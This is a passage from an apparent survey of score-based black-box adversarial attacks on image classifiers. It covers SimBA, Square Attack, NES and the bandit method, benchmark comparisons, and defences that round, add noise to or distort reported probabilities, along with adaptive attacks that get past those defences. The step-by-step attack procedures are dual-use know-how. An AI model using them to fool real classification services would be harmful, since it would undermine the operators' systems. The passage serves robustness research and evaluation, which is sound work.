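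| Attack on the latent | How it chooses a change | 360 queries | 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | Gradient estimate | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | Signs of blocks | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | Gradient estimate | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandit method | Gradient estimate with priors | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | Random search | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | Random search, one coordinate at a time | 79.6% | 70.8% |

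The bandit method beats NES on ImageNet pixels but is slightly worse than NES here. Neighbouring values of a latent may have less similar gradients than neighbouring pixels, or the settings, which came from *BlackboxBench*, may suit the bandit method less well. Chen, Cheng and colleagues did not separate these two explanations. ZOsignSGD left ConvNeXt with 34.3% accuracy, ViT-B with 24.7%, ResNet-50 with 21.1% and VGG-19 with 16.8%. This order agrees with the one Zheng and colleagues found.

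These counts are not comparable with the thousands of queries that NES needs when it works on pixels, because the diffusion attack does not limit how far the final image can differ from the original. It relies on the generator to keep the image natural-looking. By a standard measure of image quality, its images were closer to real photographs than those from any of the transfer attacks it was compared with. The strongest of those transfer attacks reduced the target model's accuracy to 17.7%.

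Chen, Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of queries for ZOsignSGD. Averaged over ResNet-50 and ViT-B, accuracy was 53.9% with 180 queries per image, 22.4% with 360 and 7.4% with 1,440. The first drop may be partly due to larger changes to the latent values, as well as to better gradient estimates. One update takes about 30 queries and changes each latent value by 0.05, so an attack with 30 queries per adjustment can probably use only half of the permitted change of 0.1. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues lowered that limit to 0.02 and kept 360 queries, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 78.9%.

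Extra queries can also be used to search for a small change to the text description that guides the diffusion model. In one variant, this search takes about as many queries as the latent attack, roughly doubling the total. SignHunter did slightly better with this variant than with twice as many queries for the latent attack (13.2% versus 14.3%), but NES did better with the larger latent attack (12.6% versus 16.3%).

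Finally, they ran a label-only attack on the same latents of ResNet-50 images. After 360 queries, accuracy was 37.9% under this attack and 20.8% under ZOsignSGD, which uses probabilities. With 7,200 queries, the label-only attack looked even weaker, with accuracy at 45.2%. It stops at the decision boundary, and many of its examples returned to the correct class once their pixels were rounded to 256 brightness levels. Part of ZOsignSGD's advantage in this comparison therefore comes from where the two attacks stop.

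## Query experiments that search at random

ZOO and NES use most of their queries to estimate a gradient. A random search instead proposes a change to the image, queries the model and keeps the change if the score improves. It uses each query only to decide whether to keep a change, so the steepness of the loss doesn't matter.

### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, which fits in under 20 lines of code. It starts with a set of directions, all perpendicular to one another and of length 1, and a step size α. To make the model stop predicting the correct class y, it repeats these steps until the label changes:

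1. Draw a direction q at random and remove it from the set.
2. Add αq to the current image and query the model. If p_y has fallen, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, try subtracting αq instead, and keep that change if p_y has fallen.
4. If neither change lowers p_y, leave the image as it was.

A targeted attack instead raises p_t, the probability of the target class. SimBA needs 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction on average, because the first sign it tries often works. Perpendicular steps cannot cancel each other, so T accepted steps of size α move the image by an L2 distance of α√T. With the α of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 accepted steps give a distance of 4.

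In the simplest version, each direction changes a single pixel value. A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, and picks its directions only from the low-frequency waves. On ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered p_y for 98% of these waves, compared with 73% of single pixel values. The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet images on the same network.

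| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, untargeted | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 |
| SimBA-DCT, untargeted | 97.8% | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 |
| SimBA, targeted | 100% | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 |
| SimBA-DCT, targeted | 96.5% | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 |

In the untargeted task, NES succeeded on 85.4% of images with a mean of 28,174 queries, and the bandit method succeeded on 80.5% with a mean of 5,251. Guo and colleagues also attacked DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. DenseNet-121 was about as vulnerable as ResNet-50, while some images on Inception-v3 took more than 10,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 network, both versions of SimBA always succeeded, with medians of about 300 queries.

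### Square Attack

SimBA's steps are small, and it cannot undo them. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, proposed much larger changes that later proposals can overwrite. They had observed that successful L-infinity perturbations usually move every pixel value by the full budget ε, either up or down, so their search considers only perturbations of this kind:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe and colour channel.
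2. Pick a square at a random position and set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, again at random for each channel.
3. Query the model and keep the square if the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival is lower than the lowest so far.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares, and stop when the label changes.

On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the sides of the squares shrink from 50 pixels to 3 over a run of 10,000 queries. Under an L2 budget, enlarging the change to one pixel means shrinking the change to another, so the L2 version erases the perturbation in one random window and uses the freed budget in another.

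The next table covers untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with at most 10,000 queries each. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Budget | Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.05 | Bandit method | 3.4%; 957; 218 | 1.4%; 727; 136 | 2.0%; 394; 36 |
| L-infinity, 0.05 | SignHunter | 1.0%; 471; 95 | 0.1%; 129; 39 | 0.3%; 95; 43 |
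| L-infinity, 0.05 | Square Attack | 0.3%; 197; 24 | 0.0%; 73; 11 | 0.0%; 31; 1 |
| L2, 5 | Bandit method | 9.8%; 1,486; 660 | 6.8%; 939; 392 | 10.2%; 511; 196 |
| L2, 5 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5%; 651; 564 | 12.7%; 582; 467 | 7.9%; 452; 360 |
| L2, 5 | Square Attack | 7.1%; 1,100; 385 | 0.7%; 616; 170 | 0.8%; 377; 109 |

SimBA-DCT's low mean on Inception-v3 is misleading because it leaves out the third of images on which the attack failed. On the images where all three L2 attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 647. The median of 1 on VGG-16 means the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

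The bandit method's results are better here than in its own paper because Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected an error in its code, which had selected the test images using incorrectly scaled inputs. The correction lowered its L2 failure rate on VGG-16 from 17.2% to 10.2%. They did not re-run NES, which had seemed better than the bandit method on this network, so it is now uncertain which of the two is better.

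Targeted attacks are harder. On Inception-v3, the L-infinity version still succeeded every time within 100,000 queries, using a mean of 4,584 queries and a median of 2,859. The L2 version failed on 33.5% of images within 60,000 queries, more than the bandit method (24.5%) or SimBA-DCT (25.5%).

Most of Square Attack's efficiency comes from changing pixels in squares. On ResNet-50, changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, raised the mean number of queries from 73 to 401. Keeping the squares but giving every pixel a separate sign raised it to 153. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage to the small square filters in a convolutional network's first layer. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions.

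The proof that the search converges applies only to the slower version with independent signs. In the faster version, a two-by-two square of one colour has no effect along some fine patterns of alternating signs, because the positive and negative contributions cancel. This violates the proof's assumptions, although the faster version works better in practice.

### What the acceptance test compares

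An attack that accepts a proposal when a score s falls makes the same decisions using g(s), for any increasing function g, because g(s) falls exactly when s does. With the same random draws, SimBA would therefore submit the same queries and end with the same image whether it used p_y or log p_y. The logarithm mattered in the Carlini-Wagner attack only because that attack uses the size of the slope.

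A margin combines two scores, so the same argument does not apply. The log-probability margin equals the logit margin, so it gives the same decisions in exact arithmetic. The raw probability margin is an increasing function of the logit margin only when there are two classes. In the example below, class 1 is correct and class 2 is the highest-scoring incorrect class.

| Image | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | p_1 − p_2 | log p_1 − log p_2 |
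|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Proposal A | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Proposal B | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

An attack on the raw margin accepts A and rejects B, while an attack on the log margin does the opposite. In A, both leading classes lose probability to the third. Class 1 loses more in absolute terms (0.08 against 0.06), so the raw margin shrinks, but class 2 loses a larger share of its probability, so the ratio p_1/p_2 rises. SimBA, which uses only p_1, would also accept A and reject B.

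All of these choices are valid, since both margins become negative exactly when class 1 loses its lead. But the searches follow different paths and may need different numbers of queries. The raw margin's flatness doesn't hinder a random search unless rounding hides the change.

Temperature can also change SimBA's decisions, even though it leaves the order of logit margins unchanged. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 10 in one image, and by 1.5 and 1.5 in another. The correct class's probability is 0.73 in the first and 0.69 in the second, so SimBA chooses the second. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.91, so SimBA chooses the first.

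Andriushchenko and colleagues found that targeted attacks took more queries with the margin loss than with the target's cross-entropy, especially on ImageNet. They suspect that the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing, so successive proposals tend to cancel each other. The cross-entropy depends only on the target's probability, p_t, so an attacker who maximises p_t would accept the same proposals.

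### Why random search exposes gradient masking

A masked gradient misleads attacks that rely on the local slope, including those that estimate it by finite differences with a tiny step. Square Attack changes many pixel values by up to 2ε at once, so it can find a lower score some distance away even if the slope at the current image is zero or points the wrong way.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity attacks. PGD with an L2 budget is known to suffer from gradient masking on this network. The table gives robust accuracy, with 10,000 queries for each query attack.

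| L2 budget | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 100 runs | Bandit method | SimBA | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

SimBA's poor results show that avoiding gradients is not enough to make an attack effective. Its step size in this test was 0.5, so 25 accepted steps used up an L2 budget of 2.5, and it could not undo a bad one. SignHunter spreads its L2 budget evenly over all 784 pixels. A budget of 2.5 therefore allows a change of only 0.09 per pixel, and the network had learned to withstand changes of 0.3.

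Two other defences act on the logits during training. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give different images similar logits, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 was 70.6% after one run of PGD and 5.0% after 10,000 runs. A single run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, lowered it to 2.6%.

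Another defence averages the model's outputs over random points around the image. On ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255, the defended model's accuracy was 76.1% under PGD and 0.4% under Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 88.4% under PGD and 15.8% under Square Attack.

Square Attack is also a useful check on models that really are robust. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, it left 88.25% accuracy, while the best white-box result was 88.13%. On a network trained with TRADES, it left 92.58%, lower than the previous best of 93.33%. These tests used 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries, or as many as a million per image, which is more practical for a tester with a copy of the model than for a customer who pays per query. Croce and Hein later included Square Attack in AutoAttack, their standard combination of attacks.

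### Saturated, rounded and noisy scores

Random search works without a gradient, but only if the reported score changes. SimBA and Square Attack both reject proposals that leave the score unchanged, so if no proposal changes the score, the image never changes either.

A 32-bit softmax rounds p_y to 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 16.6, so SimBA would reject any single step that left the margin above this value. An attacker can avoid this by maximising the sum of the other classes' probabilities instead of minimising p_y. The two objectives are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the small probabilities still change with the image after p_y has rounded to 1.

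This does not help if the model reports only four decimals, because a rival class's probability then rounds to zero above a margin of about 9.9. Starting from a margin of 12, a single proposal has to lower the margin by more than 2 before the attack can detect any progress. SimBA discards each direction after trying it, so it may lose many that would have helped. Rounding matters much less near the boundary. With two classes and a margin of 1, changing the margin by 0.0005 changes the fourth decimal.

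Square Attack has a better chance of escaping such a flat region because its first query adds stripes that change every pixel by the full budget. If the stripes change the label, as they did for at least half of the images on VGG-16, the attack needs no scores. Otherwise it must find a large enough improvement in one step, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that single updates rarely lowered the loss by much. They did not test saturated or rounded outputs, and Guo and colleagues assumed continuous scores.

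Robustmax's minimum probability sets a similar limit on the Gaussian-process hybrid. When the correct class leads by eight standard deviations, a proposed change must reduce the lead to about 6.8 standard deviations before the rival class's 32-bit probability changes. Running Square Attack could help explain why 381 MNIST attacks failed, but if it failed too, the flat output could still be the cause.

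Models that average random samples return scores that change even when the image does not. Square Attack compares each new margin with the lowest one it has recorded. If an unusually favourable sample produced that record, the attack may reject later proposals that are better. Querying the current image again, or averaging several queries for each proposal, would reduce the error but use more of the query budget. The noise in the output-averaging defence was evidently too small to prevent the attack. Some defences, including those in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* and *Dashed Line Defense*, are designed to cause wrong accept-or-reject decisions.

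### Benchmarks with a common budget

The *BlackboxBench* comparison, which Zheng and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, limits untargeted attacks to 10,000 queries and targeted attacks to 100,000. It limits perturbations to 0.03 for L-infinity and 3 for L2. On ResNet-50, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. Surrogate-based methods performed best overall, led by MCG and PRGF.

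The surrogate's advantage depends on the perturbation budget. At an L-infinity budget of 1/255, MCG and Square Attack both succeeded on 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and every other method on 100%, so a large budget hides the differences between attacks. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on five random sets of 1,000 images, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

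*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) attacked 100 images on each of five ImageNet networks, also with 10,000 queries. It compared ordinary untargeted attacks with versions that target one wrong class from early in the attack. Each cell gives the success rate without this change, then with it.

| Network | SimBA | Square Attack | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77%; 78% | 100%; 100% | 47%; 46% |
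| ResNet-18 | 85%; 90% | 100%; 100% | 37%; 35% |
| VGG-16 | 84%; 85% | 100%; 100% | 49%; 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43%; 70% | 81%; 94% | 25%; 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46%; 52% | 100%; 100% | 28%; 24% |

Square Attack leads again, but the bandit method does far worse than it did in tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, where it succeeded 98.6% of the time on ResNet-50 under an L-infinity budget. SimBA also falls from 98.6% in its own paper to 43%, although Guo and colleagues set no fixed distance limit and allowed up to 10,000 directions rather than 10,000 queries. Success rates from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly, even when the query limit looks the same.

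The losses also differ. Zheng and colleagues define the margin on probabilities, whereas *Opportunistic Target Selection* ran Square Attack with cross-entropy loss, which for an untargeted attack depends only on p_y. Lowering p_y can spread the freed probability over many wrong classes without bringing any of them close to becoming the top prediction. This probably explains why committing to one class helped both random searches on ResNet-50. Part of an attack's apparent weakness in a benchmark may therefore come from the loss it optimizes.

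In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), NES searched over perturbations made of squares and failed on 29.6%, 17.2% and 14.9% of images on three ImageNet networks, while Square Attack failed on 0.3%, 0% and 0%. Using squares is evidently not enough to match Square Attack. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of Square Attack's accept-or-reject rule, because NES apparently had to build each perturbation from 50 squares, while Square Attack can add one with every query.

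An attack can succeed often without finding the nearest adversarial example. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that Square Attack succeeded on all the selected images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A method that optimises a smoothed version of the loss matched this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with much smaller perturbations, but succeeded less often on ImageNet. Square Attack is designed to use almost the whole perturbation budget and stops at the first success, so the size of its perturbations is a poor measure of the distance to the decision boundary.

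The order reverses in the diffusion attack by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, where all four gradient-based methods beat Square Attack and SimBA. All six methods used the same loss, so a difference in loss cannot explain the result. The search space and the small budget are more likely reasons. The 360 queries per image were split across six adjustments, leaving only 60 for each, enough for SimBA to try about 40 coordinates. A square of latent values also has no special relation to the classifier's filters, which are applied to the decoded pixels.

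Benchmark results differ most on the value of surrogate networks. *TransferBench* (2025) tested attacks that craft an adversarial example on several surrogates and then refine it with queries to the target. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it found that the refinement brought "little to no benefit" over baselines without it, which seems to conflict with the *BlackboxBench* ranking.

The two findings can both be true because they come from different comparisons. *BlackboxBench* shows that adding a surrogate improves a query attack, while *TransferBench* shows that adding query refinement to a surrogate attack may achieve little. The benefit also depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Zheng and colleagues found very low transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so an attacker facing an unfamiliar architecture has reason to try Square Attack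 first, since it needs no surrogate.

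## Experiments in which the reported probabilities are altered

Query attacks depend on small differences between reported scores, so a service can hinder them by altering the scores without changing the predicted label. It might round the probabilities, add noise to them or multiply the logits by a random number. It might also make the reported loss rise as an image moves towards the decision boundary.

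An experiment on a defence that alters the reported probabilities can support the claim that the model is harder to attack through queries, because the attack needs more queries or fails within its query limit. This is different from the classifier being more robust, meaning that its adversarial examples are rarer or further from the original images, though people easily confuse the two. If the defence never changes a label, the same images fool the model with and without it, so robustness is unchanged regardless of the attack results. Noise added to the input does change some labels, so its effect on robustness has to be tested.

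### Rounding

Suppose a two-class model predicts the correct class with a logit margin of 4. Its probabilities are 0.98201 and 0.01799, which the service rounds to 0.9820 and 0.0180. If one pixel changes by t, the margin becomes 4 − t + 100t³, so the true slope at the original image is −1. The attacker estimates this slope by raising and lowering the pixel by h and comparing the log-probability margins.

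| Step h | Estimate from exact probabilities | Estimate from four decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.0021 | −1.00 | −1.35 |
| 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.79 |

At ZOO's step size of 0.0001, the smaller probability moves between 0.017984 and 0.017988. Both round to 0.0180, so the finite difference is zero. The smallest step that changes a reported digit gives a slope estimate 35% too high. A step of 0.05, about 13 of the 256 brightness levels, leaves little rounding error but introduces another error, because the attacker now measures the average slope over a range in which the margin curves.

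Rounding is less effective against attacks that change many pixels at once. NES nudges the whole image, which usually moves the probabilities further than nudging one pixel by the same amount, and Square Attack takes much larger steps. None of the three 2026 papers discussed below includes rounding in its comparison of defences.

### Random noise

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, added Gaussian noise to the returned probabilities. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 shifts the logarithm of the smaller probability by about 0.056 in each query. Subtracting two such answers and dividing by 2h, with h = 0.0001, gives an error of about 390 in a slope of 1. Averaging n answers divides the error by √n, so the attacker would need about 150,000 answers at each point to reduce the error to the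 size of the slope. With h = 0.05, the error is only 0.8 without averaging.

The noise rarely changes the label. If the top two probabilities differ by d and the noise has standard deviation s, the chance that they swap is Φ(−d/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.001, the chance is 24% for a gap of 0.001 but about one in a trillion for a gap of 0.01.

Khan and colleagues found that the noise greatly reduced ZOO's success, even when the attacker averaged the answers and ran twice as many iterations. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded on the same models after they averaged a few samples, so the noise had made attacking through queries harder without making the networks more robust.

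Other defences add the noise to the image before classifying it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, point out that the noise must be large enough to disturb the small differences the attacker measures but small enough to preserve the predictions. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested such noise against eight query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and report that accuracy hardly fell. *Closing the Gap* (2023) suggests that defending only low-confidence inputs might be enough. This is plausible because an attack usually has to pass through low confidence to reach the decision boundary, while most ordinary images are far from that boundary.

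Later tests were less favourable. Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network protected by input noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The attack succeeded on 57% of images with one query per proposal and on 95% when it averaged 25 queries per proposal, though the two figures come from samples of different sizes. The noise also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

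### Making the loss point the wrong way

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, replaced noise with a deterministic change to the logits. Their defence, AAA, divides the margin l between the top two logits into intervals of length τ and reverses its direction within each interval:

reported margin = c − α(l − c), with c = (⌊l/τ⌋ + ½)τ

Here c is the middle of the interval, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With the paper's settings of τ = 6 and α = 1, a true margin l between 0 and 6 is reported as 6 − l. If an attack lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attack rejects the change. As the true margin falls, the reported margin drops only when the true margin crosses into the next interval. A second version uses a sine curve, so the reported margin rises and falls smoothly.

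AAA is also designed to keep the reported confidence accurate. It runs 100 steps of Adam on the logits to bring the margin close to its target and the top probability close to a calibrated value. These two aims can conflict, because a margin of 0.1 limits the top probability to 0.525, so the result is a compromise between them.

The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network after 2,500 queries, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

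| | No defence | Adversarial training | Input noise | AAA, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.78% | 87.02% | 91.05% | 94.84% |
| Calibration error | 3.52% | 11.00% | 6.32% | 2.46% |
| Square Attack | 0.09% | 67.44% | 49.15% | 80.59% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% | 66.79% | 47.82% | 76.71% |
| SimBA | 3.95% | 75.85% | 64.34% | 83.36% |
| NES | 12.24% | 81.01% | 68.19% | 85.95% |
| Bandit method | 41.03% | 76.25% | 41.65% | 78.36% |

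AAA scores higher than adversarial training under every attack, although only adversarial training changes which images fool the network. Chen, Huang and colleagues say that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness. They add that it would raise a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, "in an undesirable manner", so testing the defended model that way would give an inflated figure.

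### Attacks that change direction

An attacker who suspects that the loss is reversed can search for a higher loss instead of a lower one. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested this using Square Attack with 100 queries. Accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31% under the linear version of AAA, but it was still 76.41% under the sine version. They concluded that the sine version could mislead adaptive attackers too.

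Two papers from 2026 showed that 100 queries were too few to test the defense. Both describe attacks that switch between lowering and raising the loss whenever they stop making progress. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 network with the sine version. Switching raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, and the mean number of queries for successful attacks rose from 115 to 2,946. *Dashed Line Defense*, by Fu, Guo and Luo, reports the same weakness on ImageNet with 2,500 queries. RegNet-Y's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine version and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear one.

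### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues proposed a defence that multiplies all the logits by a positive random number m, drawn afresh for each query. The ratio between any two probabilities then becomes

p'_i / p'_j = (p_i / p_j)^m

The reported log-probability margin is m times its true value, and the order of the classes stays the same. The factor m was drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 10 or from 0.5 to 1,000.

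Suppose the current image has a true margin of 2.0 and a proposal lowers it to 1.9. With m drawn between 0.5 and 10, the better image receives the lower reported margin only about 53% of the time. Square Attack is especially vulnerable because it compares each proposal with the lowest margin reported so far, which a single low draw of m can set. An m near 0.5 gives a reported margin about a tenth of what an average draw would give, and few later proposals can beat it.

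The table gives attack success rates with 10,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, m up to 10 | CIFAR-10, m up to 1,000 | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, m up to 10 | ImageNet, m up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandit method | 100% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
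| SignHunter | 100% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| ZOsignSGD | 94.6% | 64.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

The experiments used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The defence did not change the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, but it raised the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrow range and to 4.5% with the wide one. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that the defence suits applications that need correct labels more than reliable confidence.

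In a separate test with m up to 10, Square Attack succeeded on 51.3% of images with 1,000 queries and on 56.4% with 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues interpret this levelling off as "genuine robustness" rather than delay, but an attack stuck on a misleading record would explain it equally well. Averaging repeated queries removes much of the protection. Success rose from 40% to 55% when the attack averaged 10 queries per proposal, and to 74% when it averaged 100.

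The attacker may not need to average. Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss to be independent of scale, so it has the same value for every m, and a single query would reveal that value if the output kept enough digits. Probabilities often would not keep enough when m can reach 1,000, but Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits themselves. They did not test a scale-free loss, so how well the defence would withstand one is unknown.

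### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues reasoned that any smooth curve gives the attacker a usable direction for a while, so they broke the curve into pieces. Their defence also divides the margin into intervals of length τ = 6. Within each interval, the reported margin follows one of two lines. For a true margin l between 0 and 6, they are

upper line: 1.8 + 0.7·l

lower line: 1.8 − 0.3·l

The lines alternate every 0.12 units of true margin. A better adversarial image gets a lower reported margin on the upper line, as it should, but a higher one on the lower line.

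Suppose an attack starts from an image with a true margin of 3.0, which appears as 3.9. It then finds an image with a true margin of 2.85, which falls on the lower line and appears as 0.945, so it accepts that image. After that, it rejects images with true margins of 2.5 and 2.3, even though they are closer to misclassification, because their margins appear as 3.55 and 1.11. It can move on only by finding an image that the model already misclassifies.

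Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. Besides the standard attack, they tried the direction-switching tactic and two other tactics that sometimes accept a worse image to escape such traps. Each cell gives accuracy under the standard attack, then under the most effective of the four attacks.

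| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6%; 1.6% | 3.1%; 3.1% | 15.1%; 15.1% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 53.3%; 53.1% | 53.8%; 53.8% | 73.0%; 73.0% |
| AAA, sine | 52.4%; 36.8% | 61.7%; 41.5% | 70.5%; 56.3% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4%; 22.2% | 79.9%; 17.5% | 91.9%; 40.6% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3%; 60.9% | 76.4%; 66.3% | 91.0%; 81.4% |

The most effective tactic against the new defence was simulated annealing, which accepts worse images less often as the attack proceeds. But annealing is a weak attack even on an undefended network. It left WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy when undefended and 60.9% with the defence. With 1,500 queries and an L2 budget of 10, the figures were 69.8% and 70.6%. The worst-case results in the table may therefore reflect the weakness of annealing more than the strength of the defence, and a better adaptive attack could lower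 them.

An attacker who knew the defence's settings could undo the mapping and recover the true margin from a single answer. In the interval from 0 to 6, the lower line gives values below 1.8 and the upper line gives values above it, so the reported margin shows which line produced it. The defence therefore depends on keeping its settings secret, and none of the four tactics relied on the attacker knowing them.

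Fu and colleagues also proved a limit on the standard attack's success against a variant of the defence that chooses the line at random, taking the upper one with probability p. If no step changes the margin by more than ε, the attack succeeds with probability at most p raised to the power ⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, or about 3% for p = ½ and ε = 1. Yet the standard attack fooled WideResNet-50 on 28% of images. The proof assumes that every image starts with a margin of at least τ, and Square Attack's opening stripes can change the margin by far more than 1. Fu and colleagues advise against the random variant in practice because an attacker can repeat a query until both answers appear. With p = ½ this takes three queries on average, although their formula gives five.

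The defence leaves every predicted label unchanged, but it can distort confidence badly. It changes a margin of 5.9 to 0.03, for example, which in a two-class problem lowers the confidence from 99.7% to 51%. Fu and colleagues do not report the calibration error.

### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, the newest of the three defences, computes the Jacobian for each query, which contains the slope of every logit with respect to every pixel, and uses it to find which way an attacker should move. It then searches for a new set of probabilities whose margin appears to slope the opposite way, while limiting the total change in the probabilities to 0.5 and keeping the top class the same. To make the search manageable, it assumes that the altered logits have the same Jacobian as the original ones. On ImageNet it changes only 20 of the 1,000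 probabilities before rescaling them to add up to 1.

The paper tests 1,000 images per dataset with at most 1,000 queries each. The table gives attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 or an L2 budget of 1. BruSLeAttack changes only a few pixels.

| Attack | No defence | Random scaling, m up to 10 | AAA, sine | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit method, L2 | 82.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
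| Bandit method, L-infinity | 98.0% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 99.4% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, L-infinity | 99.0% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.8% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 38.6% |

On ImageNet the advantage is less consistent. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, gradient confusion reduced Square Attack's success under L-infinity from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA reduced it to 26.7%. AAA also did better against SignHunter.

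The defence did not lower accuracy, but it distorted the probabilities more than any of the others. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to an average of 0.58 per image, which amounts to moving 29 percentage points from some classes to others. The average was 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for AAA. The paper does not report calibration error. Computing the Jacobian and the new probabilities adds about 15% to the time per prediction.

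The gradient explanation is weaker than the results. The apparent direction would have to differ from the true one by more than 90° to send an attacker the wrong way, but the average difference was only 25° to 28° over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images. By the paper's theorem, an angle θ makes an attacker misjudge a very small random step with a probability of at least θ/180°, or about 15% here. An attack that judged 85% of its steps correctly should still make progress. Under L-infinity, Square Attack's successes took 11 queries on average with the defence and 112 without it, so the attack seems to have succeeded almost at once or not at all. Sudden jumps in the returned scores might explain this better than the angle does, because they can leave the attack with a best score it cannot improve on.

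A second theorem, on attacks that estimate gradients, shows that the defence raises an upper bound on the gradient remaining after a given number of steps. This does not prove that the defence slows the attack, because that would require a lower bound. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the analysis behind input noise.

In the adaptive tests on ViT-B/16, averaging had a success rate of 24.0% against gradient confusion, and direction switching had 30.1%. Both are below the 33.8% that the ordinary Square Attack achieved, apparently with the same budget. Averaging could not have helped because this defence always returns the same output for the same query, so nine of the ten queries used on each proposal were redundant. No attack designed for gradient confusion has been tried yet.

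### What the labels still give away

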